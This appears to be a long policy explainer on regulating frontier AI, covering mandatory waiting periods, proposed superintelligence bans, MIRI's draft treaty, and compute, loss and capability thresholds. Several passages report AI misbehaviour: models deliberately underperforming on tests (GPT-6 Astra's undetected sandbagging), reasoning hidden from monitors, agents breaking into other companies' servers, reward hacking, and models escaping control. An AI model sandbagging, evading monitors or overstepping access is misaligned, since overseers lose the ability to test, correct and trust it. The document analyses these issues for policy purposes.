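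### Whether the rules would favour the leaders

The November essay drew another accusation of regulatory capture, this time from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, whose remarks Freedom Bunker reproduces. Anthropic had gone public eleven days earlier, which made its motives look worse.

Under Amodei's outline, a small startup would not have to wait, because the law would not apply to it. The effect on competition among the largest companies depends on whose models a new one must greatly surpass before the wait applies, which the outline does not specify. If the comparison is with the best model from any company, only the leader waits, and its rivals can catch up. If it is with the company's own previous model, a company in third place also waits, and the ranking is more likely to stay the same. Comparing with the best model is fairer to competitors, but a second company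 could then automate its research without delay as long as it stayed slightly behind the leader.

Le Pogam also complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials who could shut it down. The export controls on Fable 5 show why that matters. Officials have less room to punish a particular company when every qualifying model faces an automatic wait than when they can block models. Discretion to extend the wait restores some of that room, so a statute should require officials to publish their reasons for each extension and allow a quick appeal.

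### Many small upgrades

A developer could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. If the law defined "significantly greater capabilities" as a 20% higher score on some official test, for example, the developer could make three upgrades of 10% each, use each one for research immediately, and end up with a score 33% higher.

The law could prevent this by comparing every version with the last one that completed a wait. The second upgrade, at 21%, would then trigger the rule. This would also cover improvements from further training or better tools, which can make an old model much more capable without a new pretraining run. But the rule would depend on the official test, and a developer could train its models to do badly on it, or a model might deliberately do badly. According to NDTV Profit, Amodei thought in September that limits on using AI to improve AI might be easier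 to circumvent than checks on how a model behaves.

Selling a new model during the waiting period creates another loophole, because a rival could buy access and use it for AI research while the company that built it could not. The law would have to ban everyone from using the model this way, and the seller would have to distinguish a rival's AI research from ordinary programming.

Tech Trenches objects that even the voluntary 14-day rule has this kind of problem, since Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is useful for both safety and products. Evaluators could review disputed projects, and a statute could require the company to log every use of the new model during the wait. These measures would probably catch a research team that openly ignored the rule, but it would be much harder to catch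 one that learned from the new model's safety work and then used the old model to apply those lessons to the next generation.

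## Proposals to prohibit superintelligent AI

Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses people at almost all intellectual work. Supporters of prohibition would forbid anyone to build it until researchers know how to control it, and some would forbid it permanently. A 90-day wait helps only if evaluators can find a dangerous fault in a new model and the company can repair it, and these supporters doubt that either would happen with superintelligence.

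### The argument from irreversible failure

Engineers usually make a technology safe by studying its failures. After an air crash, investigators find the faulty part and airlines replace it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody could learn this way from superintelligence. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk. They expect the hardest control problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a mistake, so the first serious failure might leave nobody able to investigate it.

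They also doubt that companies will solve these problems in time. Training automatically sets hundreds of billions of numbers in a model, and no engineer can adjust them by hand to give it a particular goal. Developers still cannot reliably stop their models from lying to users or cheating on tasks, which should be far easier than controlling an AI smarter than they are.

The case for prohibition rests on five premises, and people who want to slow AI down accept most of them:

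| Premise | Do supporters of a slower pace accept it? |
|---|---|
| Companies may build superintelligence within years | Largely, though the Institute for Progress is unsure how much automated research will speed up progress |
| Nobody yet knows how to control it | Yes; Amodei wants more time for this research |
| Losing control could be irreversible | Yes, as a serious possibility |
| Clear evidence of danger may come too late | Partly; they would rely on capability thresholds and tests |
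| Safety research cannot be trusted to catch up while companies keep building stronger models | No; Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk |

The main disagreement is over the last two, whether AI can do much of the safety research and whether tests can give enough warning. Many companies hope to rely on AI for this research. Scher and colleagues argue that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, while stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust with it. This is a good reason not to rely on the plan, but it does not show that the plan will fail. OpenAI could not reliably detect when GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperformed on tests, so a threshold based on test results might not give the warning its supporters expect.

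### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* calls for the ban to last until most scientists agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. A signatory writing in Asia Times stressed that the statement called for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause campaigners requested in 2023.

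More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from the left and right, had signed the Statement on Superintelligence when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* covered it. A comment under plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) cites polling in which 64% of respondents opposed developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development.

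The statement does not say who would judge whether scientists agree, or what would count as public consent. That vagueness probably helped it attract such varied supporters, but a legislature would have to settle both questions.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on September 23 as S. 5493, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause and a licensing scheme.

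The bill proposed by Casar and Sanders would ban superintelligence and systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people, or modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* also lists the ability to evade shutdown and make unauthorised cyberattacks, and reports that the ban would extend to owning or funding such systems.

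The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold that a new secretary of artificial intelligence would adjust every year. Until the secretary's department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or release one that was not already public. Read literally, the ban would stop a developer from retraining a released model to refuse dangerous requests, unless the law exempted such repairs. The length of the pause would depend partly on how fast the administration hired staff.

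After the pause, developers would submit plans to the department before starting work and would need its approval before release. The department could also order a company to modify a dangerous system, disconnect it from the internet or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

People who recklessly broke certain provisions of the bill could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution.

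Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. He said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, which also wants Congress to act, told Roll Call that it preferred "a more measured approach".

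The bill's prospects improved in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress, but Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January. If it passes, Trump could veto it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new Democratic majorities at 56 of 100 senators and at least 259 of 435 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted to override a veto, they would need 11 more senators and about 31 more representatives.

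Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor, also plans a narrower bill to prohibit models that can improve themselves until federal safeguards are in place.

### Whether the definition would work

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could qualify as artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that equals people at most mental work (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). So the definition of superintelligence might already have applied to a product on sale.

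*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary released that day by Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It did not specify which humans. Astra, which outscored most virologists on one of OpenAI's biology tests, would very likely qualify if the comparison was with a typical adult. It would probably not qualify if the comparison was with the best specialist in each field. OpenAI judged that access to the model did not amount to giving each of its researchers a capable engineer.

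The sponsors had tightened the wording by September 23. According to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, which reprints their announcement, the system must now exceed "human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". A system that only matches human performance no longer qualifies, but the wording still doesn't specify which humans to compare it with. A separate test covers any AI able to destroy or disempower humanity, regardless of how it performs in other areas.

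The Future of Life Institute's petition uses a much stricter definition of superintelligence, which no 2026 model meets. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quotes the definition as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

None of these definitions identifies a system before someone builds it. A company planning a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations would know the computing power, data and cost, but it could not list the finished model's abilities in advance, so its lawyers could not say whether the model would outperform people in most fields.

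The bill's recklessness standard helps a little because prosecutors would generally have to prove only that the developers ignored a serious risk they knew about, not that they expected to create superintelligence. A defendant could still ask which test results should have warned them, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids.

The compute threshold and the review of development plans would be the main ways to stop a system before it is built. The precursor traits are easier to test for than superintelligence, but developers can usually observe them only after at least some training. The traits are also very broad. OpenAI's agents have already broken into another company's servers, and almost any chatbot can deceive someone. Unless the department set demanding thresholds for each trait, the permanent ban could cover models that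 companies already sell.

An earlier bill from Senator Josh Hawley uses a narrower description. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, its testing programme would assess systems that can work independently for long periods, match or exceed people in most fields, and potentially modify themselves to escape control. Requiring all three abilities would exclude ordinary chatbots, but inspectors would still need a working system to test.

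### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would avoid most of this problem by regulating computing power and research. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The cap is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold for frontier models. It would have prohibited DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train.

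To enforce the cap, governments would have to know where the chips are. They would find existing ones through mandatory reporting, sales records, electricity use and intelligence work, and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to those facilities.

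The 16-chip limit fits the compute thresholds quite well. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, 16 chips would need about 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and five years to reach 10^24. But better methods would weaken the limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year:

operations needed after four years = 10^24 ÷ 3^4 ≈ 1.2 × 10^22

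The same 16 chips could then train an equally capable model in about three weeks. The treaty would therefore also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes compliance harder to verify. It would still allow specialised AI, such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, and governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

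The halt could last for decades. Possible conditions for ending it include a years-long record of solving control problems and a single, globally monitored project to develop stronger AI. If a country broke the rules or refused to join, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting that country's AI projects.

The November 2025 draft mostly lets people keep running existing models, because it assumes that governments will stop training before anyone has built a catastrophically dangerous one. Scher and colleagues say that once such a model exists, or one that can automate much of AI research, governments must control its use too. OpenAI has since classified Astra's cyber ability as Critical, which weakens the draft's assumption. A treaty signed now might therefore need the more invasive controls that the draft is designed to avoid.

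### Objections to a ban

**Enforcement and secret programmes.** A country could sign the treaty and build superintelligence in secret. A training run of 10^26 operations in one year needs about 8,000 chips, which would cost roughly $250 million at the draft's 2025 prices, an amount many governments could afford. Intelligence agencies would have a reasonable chance of noticing that many chips. But if efficiency tripled each year, about 900 chips would be enough after two years, and those would be harder to notice.

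Scher and colleagues compare their proposed treaty with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties and probably limited the number of nuclear states. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still built nuclear weapons. A ban on superintelligence would need a better record because, by its supporters' own argument, a single failure could be fatal. Supporters reply that even an imperfect ban is safer than an open race. That is plausible if the ban slows every developer, but less so if it stops only the most careful ones. It is also unclear whether Washington and Beijing would agree to any such treaty.

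**Lost benefits.** A ban would delay any cures that superintelligence might find. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose superintelligence would prevent a tenth of those deaths, but building it now carried a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive:

- deaths that a 20-year ban fails to prevent = 6 million × 20 = 120 million
- expected deaths from building it now = 10% × 8 billion = 800 million

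The ban prevents more deaths than it causes if it removes more than 15% of the risk of extinction. If the chance of extinction were only 1%, the expected deaths would fall to 80 million, and even a ban that removed all of the risk would cause more deaths than it prevented. Counting future generations would make extinction far worse.

CBS News reports that Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody can reliably estimate this chance. But if so, it is also hard to defend an estimate low enough to justify building superintelligent AI.

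A ban would give governments the power to track chips, monitor laboratories and question scientists about their work. Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian government could misuse these powers, and suggest narrow legal authority and international oversight as protection. They also argue that without a ban, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling the most powerful technology ever made. This is a strong reply if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, the surveillance would begin long before the danger it is meant to prevent.

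The research organisation RAND prefers to keep more options open. According to *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), RAND recommends investing now in AI safety and in technology to verify future agreements. This would make a later ban easier to enforce, but supporters of prohibition fear that the ban would come too late.

### What a ban needs that a licensing scheme does not

Under a ban on superintelligent AI, developers need to know before they start whether a project is prohibited. In practice, this means limiting things officials can measure, such as computing power. A licensing office does not have to define superintelligence, because it can decide on each application separately.

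A licensing scheme can do some good even if it covers only the largest companies in one country, because it makes their models safer. A ban on superintelligence has to cover anyone who could build it, including foreign governments and, as methods improve, fairly small groups. It also has to restrict ideas, because a paper on more efficient training could let people build a prohibited system with chips that nobody monitors. A licensing office can leave such a paper alone and examine the models that result.

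A ban needs a way to end unless legislators intend it to be permanent. The Sanders and Casar bill has no scientific test for lifting its ban, so Congress would have to amend the law to end it. The Statement on Superintelligence requires a scientific consensus before its proposed ban is lifted, but scientists could test their methods only on weaker systems while the ban lasted. If the hardest control problems appear only in superintelligence, as Scher and colleagues expect, success on weaker systems might never persuade the doubters.

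## Which developers and models the rules should cover

A law that requires licenses, disclosures or audits has to define who must comply, even if a licensing office then judges each application separately. American legislators have mostly used training compute to do this, usually combined with a company's revenue or spending. Since November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have argued publicly about measures that depend more on what a model can do.

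Ideally, a developer would know before training whether a rule applies to it, and an inspector could verify this. It is hard to find a measure that allows both and also identifies the most dangerous models.

### Training compute

A developer has to reserve chips for a large training run, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use. An inspector can check the total from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran, without anyone having to agree on what the model can do.

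Training compute may be a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the federal Frontier Act all use 10^26 as a threshold. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any training run above that figure, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

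These laws still cover Anthropic, because one model above the 10^26 threshold makes a company a frontier developer. But many of the duties concern frontier models, and Claude models below the threshold don't count as frontier models. In the U.S. House of Representatives text of the Frontier Act, for instance, a developer's safety framework has to cover "each frontier model", and the reportable incidents all involve frontier models. If a Claude model below the threshold escaped Anthropic's control, the bill would apparently not require a report.

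Like SB 53, the Frontier Act counts compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial changes after the original training run, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting one model's training into stages. The Act's definition doesn't mention compute used for experiments or for generating a new model's training data with an older model.

Outsiders have repeatedly guessed wrong about compute. The business professor Ethan Mollick published a correction after Anthropic told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (Willison, 2025). Sam McCandlish of Anthropic says people still overestimate the company's figures. An official with access to the company's records could check the actual numbers, but a legislator relying on public estimates could easily set a threshold too high.

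McCandlish says Anthropic called the compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that since June it has recommended 10^25 for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most rivals because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. He also says the Hugging Face break-in fell outside regulation because of the compute threshold, though California's officials gave a different explanation.

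Earlier signs suggested that compute might be a poor guide. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that new laws assumed progress would come from ever larger pretraining runs just as companies were turning to "reasoning", in which a model does more computing while it answers. GPT-5, released that August, used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, according to estimates from the research group Epoch AI cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Continuing the trend toward larger runs would have taken about 10^27 operations.

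### How fast a fixed threshold goes out of date

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with less compute. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *capabilities index* describes the method: combine models' scores on many tests with data on their training compute, then separate statistically how much of the improvement came from extra compute and how much from better software. If the rate stays constant:

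operations needed after t years = 10^26 ÷ 6^t

The authors of the draft treaty on superintelligence used a slower estimate, a threefold gain each year. The table shows both.

| Years after the law sets its threshold | Operations needed, threefold gain | Operations needed, sixfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

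At the sixfold rate, a model trained two years later could match the abilities of a 10^26 model with less than 3% of the compute. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would offset about 15 months of progress, or 25 months at the threefold rate. Both rates are averages, and progress could suddenly speed up. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks AI could produce an "avalanche" of pretraining advances as soon as 2027.

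Legislators could let the threshold fall each year, but it would soon cover very small projects. With the chips in the earlier examples, 4.6 × 10^23 operations would take 37 chips about a year. Many university departments could run a project of that size, and few of them would be building anything dangerous.

The Frontier Act, by contrast, lets the under secretary of commerce raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. Yet the bill also requires the official to choose thresholds that cover the models presenting catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold. The official must review the thresholds at least every two years. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of 36 over two years, and Congress would have to amend the law to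 lower the threshold.

A threshold that can only rise still has some merit, because it stops officials from extending the law to small companies without a vote in Congress. If developers were using much more compute for each new model, it would also keep the law focused on the largest models, while a fixed threshold would cover more and more ordinary ones. But Kaplan's figures are evidence that compute isn't growing this way at Anthropic. Most of the dangers that concern legislators also don't depend on how a model compares with others. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is no safer because better models exist, unless defences have improved in the meantime.

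### Pachocki's proposal to limit pretraining loss

Pachocki proposed a different measure on November 22. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it does so:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

If text were perfectly predictable, a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. The loss here uses the natural logarithm, so a loss of 0.904 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 40%, and a loss of 0.732 means about 48%. "Perplexity" is the same measure on another scale.

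In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gave the loss of the company's models on code they had not seen in training. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. Below 0.8, models developed what he calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. He expects more such abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

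He therefore wants developers to agree not to cross limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitoring of a model's written reasoning. He did not name the first limit.

Loss stays useful for comparing the best models for longer than an ordinary test, on which they soon get nearly everything right. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which is later than they can estimate compute but earlier than they can test the finished model. A METR employee posting as Tenobrus, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thought loss was a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because efficiency gains appear to drive so much of the recent acceleration.

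Those gains also leave little time to agree on a limit. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. OpenAI's best internal model in November had a loss of 0.732. If the newer trend continued, the company would reach 0.70 about two and a half months later and 0.68 about four months later. This is a rough projection from few models, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly a measurement artefact.

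Pachocki admits that companies can't yet compare their models' losses, because they train and test on different data. A regulator could test every company's model on the same secret text, but a sample of novels would understate the abilities of a model trained heavily on code. He also concedes that loss doesn't capture progress made after pretraining, which became Kaplan's main objection.

### Kaplan's reply

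Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and compared them with scores on AECI, the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. These are the scores for four OpenAI models, as reported by IT之家:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

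GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher, largely because of reinforcement learning. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's data, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. (The two companies' losses are on different scales, so 0.279 does not mean that Claude predicts text better.)

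Kaplan also thinks companies could make their pretraining losses look worse while giving up almost nothing. Developers normally reduce the size of a model's learning steps towards the end of pretraining, which improves the loss. A company close to the limit could change that schedule and recover the lost ability during reinforcement learning. Customers wouldn't notice, since they don't choose models by their pretraining loss.

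His last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of practice environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase a high score instead of doing what its developers want. In an automated audit of four recent Claude models, misaligned behaviour fell as the base models got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence, as Kaplan more or less admits, because all four models come from one company and Fable 5.2 was the most aware that it was being tested.

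OpenAI has the opposite worry, that a stronger base model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, so monitors can't read it. Kaplan accepts that this is happening but expects that stronger models will also be better monitors.

The figures are good evidence against using loss alone, though Pachocki had proposed using it alongside "other measurements". Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up research. The two disagree mainly about which measure should count most.

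### Measured capability

The most direct trigger for the rules is a model's capabilities. This trigger would cover a dangerous model trained with little compute and exempt a huge but harmless one. But nobody knows a model's capabilities before training, so a rule against starting a dangerous training run would still need a forecast of them.

A law could rely on a test for a particular danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a study that compares how often novices with and without access to a model succeed at simulating the main steps of a biological attack. The result bears directly on the danger, but such a study takes time and covers only one threat. An index of overall ability is quicker and more general. Somewhat like an IQ score, it combines results from tests of different difficulty into one estimate, giving a model more credit for passing a hard test than an easy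 one.

An index score is an estimate. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If a law covered models scoring 155 or higher, Google and a regulator could each reasonably argue their side of whether Gemini 3 Pro was covered. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, describes a revision that gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. That would help a court, but the law would still have to specify whether the middle or the top of the range counts.

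Another problem is that nobody has a capability scale on which one extra point always means the same improvement, as one degree Celsius always means the same increase in temperature (Lewis 2026, *General capability*). This matters more for a limit on the speed of progress than for a fixed threshold, because a legislature that allowed ten points of improvement a year would not know whether the next ten were as dangerous as the last ten.

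Kaplan argues that companies would find a capability score harder to manipulate than loss, because to lower their score they would have to sell a worse product or lie. This is convincing for models on sale, but an internal research model has no customers, and its developer could test it with poor instructions or without its best tools. Even Kaplan's comparison of Anthropic and OpenAI is uneven, since Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models as the public gets them. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends including some private tests in the index and letting outsiders run it on internal models. Neither measure fully solves the problem of a model that deliberately underperforms.

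The same proposal suggests a way to regulate one important use, AI research, without measuring capability. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. An inspector would need to check when the model finished training and whether a "new" model was really an old one with further training.

### Regulating the company

Another approach is to choose companies and apply the rules to everything they build. A company knows last year's revenue and spending before it begins a training run, and an accountant can check both. The rules would cover its internal models from the start, and no one would need to decide whether each new version qualifies.

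Anthropic's figures make it attractive to cover models before they go on sale. An internal model scored 181.8 on the company's index in September, and one had reached 186.3 by November. The best model it had released by early December, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. A rule that applied only when a model went on sale would have missed the company's most capable model throughout that period.

Spending may also be a better sign of a company's research capacity than the size of its largest training run. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company that spread its compute across these uses could be at the frontier without training any single model with more than 10^26 operations.

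Existing laws and proposals mostly combine company size with compute, and the way they combine them matters a great deal. Consider three invented developers:

- Company A earns $10 billion a year and has frontier models, but has never used more than 8 × 10^25 operations on one.
- Company B has no revenue, spends $2 billion a year of investors' money on AI research, and has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations.
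- Company C earns $20 million a year and gives away the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations.

| Rule | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Not covered | Basic duties, no fines | Not covered |
| Frontier Act | Not covered | Basic duties | Not covered |
| Anthropic's June proposal | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| EU AI Act, strictest duties | Presumed covered | Presumed covered once it offers the model in the EU | Presumed covered |

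Neither American law covers Company A, however much it earns, because both apply only above a compute threshold it does not reach. Company B avoids the heavier duties because SB 53 imposes them only on companies with high revenue, and the Frontier Act only on those with both high revenue and high spending. Anthropic's proposal covers both companies because it sets a lower compute threshold and accepts either high revenue or high spending. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight*, the proposal would probably apply to only a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta.

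If a law used spending alone, instead of compute, to decide which developers it covers, a carmaker that spent $2 billion on self-driving software would need a plan for preventing biological attacks. Covering only companies that develop general-purpose models would avoid most such cases. Large developers also make many harmless models, so it would be sensible to use spending to decide who must have a safety framework, and capability tests to decide which of their models need strong safeguards.

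### Small and open-weight developers

Company C is the hard case for this approach. A small developer can cheaply acquire some of the abilities of a larger company's model by training its own model on the larger model's answers, a technique called distillation. If it publishes the weights, nobody can withdraw them. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Dwarkesh cites an Epoch AI finding that open models lag the best closed ones by only about four months, and argues that distillation helps explain why the gap is so small.

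One argument for company-based rules is that dangerous abilities usually appear first at the biggest developers. Under a law with good reporting requirements, officials would have around four months to warn hospitals or fix software before an open model had the same abilities. This short lead would help much more against a cyberattack than against a new pathogen.

Rules for leading developers may also slow those behind them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not copy or learn from them. If American companies withheld their models, Chinese developers would have less to learn from. But this effect lasts only while the models stay private, and it would not slow a small developer that finds a cheaper method of its own.

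The EU's compute threshold covers Company C, but it would miss a distilled model trained with a tenth of the compute. Only a capability test could reliably identify that model. Requiring every small developer to pay for a full study with novices would be excessive, so a regulator could run a short, free test on any general-purpose model whose developer planned to publish the weights, and require a full assessment only if the model came close to a dangerous level of capability.

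### Evidence that would favour each trigger

Kaplan's disclosure covers only one company, which believes it is unusually efficient. Regulators could ask every large developer for the total compute behind each model, including internal ones, and compare it with the results of dangerous-capability tests. If nearly all the dangerous models were above 10^26, the present threshold would be good enough for now. If several were below 10^25, even the threshold Anthropic proposed would be too high.

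For pretraining loss to determine which models the rules cover, several companies would have to measure their base models on the same hidden text, and the results would have to predict dangerous abilities after reinforcement learning. The four OpenAI models in Kaplan's comparison are discouraging early evidence. A loss limit might still work as a warning if large falls in loss reliably came before new abilities, as Pachocki believes they did in mathematics.

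A capability index would be worth writing into law if independent testers got nearly the same scores as the developer and those scores predicted success in realistic tests such as the simulated biological attack. So far, whether progress appears to be accelerating can depend on the measure used. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three capability metrics but not on a fourth.

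The case for basing the rules on company size depends on which developers reach dangerous abilities first. The break-ins disclosed in 2026 involved models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. This supports starting with the biggest developers, although they may also look hardest for such incidents. If a small or open-weight developer reached a dangerous ability first, or within weeks of the leaders, that would be strong evidence against basing the rules on size.

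## Whether dangerous autonomy can be measured before it does harm

Choosing which developers a law covers achieves little if nobody notices when one of their models becomes dangerous. Every proposal for new safeguards, except outright prohibition, depends on somebody noticing in time. A company's threshold, an auditor's opinion and an order to block a model all start from a finding about what the model can do or has done, which can come from a test, a company's internal records or an accident. In 2026 researchers learned a great deal from all three sources, but some of it months late.

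### Time horizons

The best-known measure of autonomy is the time horizon, developed by METR, the nonprofit that introduced the idea of safety frameworks. It is the length of task at which an AI agent succeeds half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals to attempt most of its hundred or more tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed.
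2. An agent attempts each task six times.
3. Staff check whether the agent cheated and whether it had a large enough computing budget.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task, and finds the length at which the chance is 50%.

The curve is logistic and has this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^s)

The number s determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For example, a hypothetical agent with a time horizon of 8 hours and s = 1 has an 80% chance of finishing a 2-hour task and a 20% chance of finishing a 32-hour one. The 2-hour figure matters to a manager who wants reliable work, but a defender has to worry about the 32-hour figure because an attacker can keep trying. Five independent attempts at the 32-hour task would succeed at least once about two-thirds of the time. Real attempts are less independent.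 GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of METR's tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, and always failed on another third.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these estimates:

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

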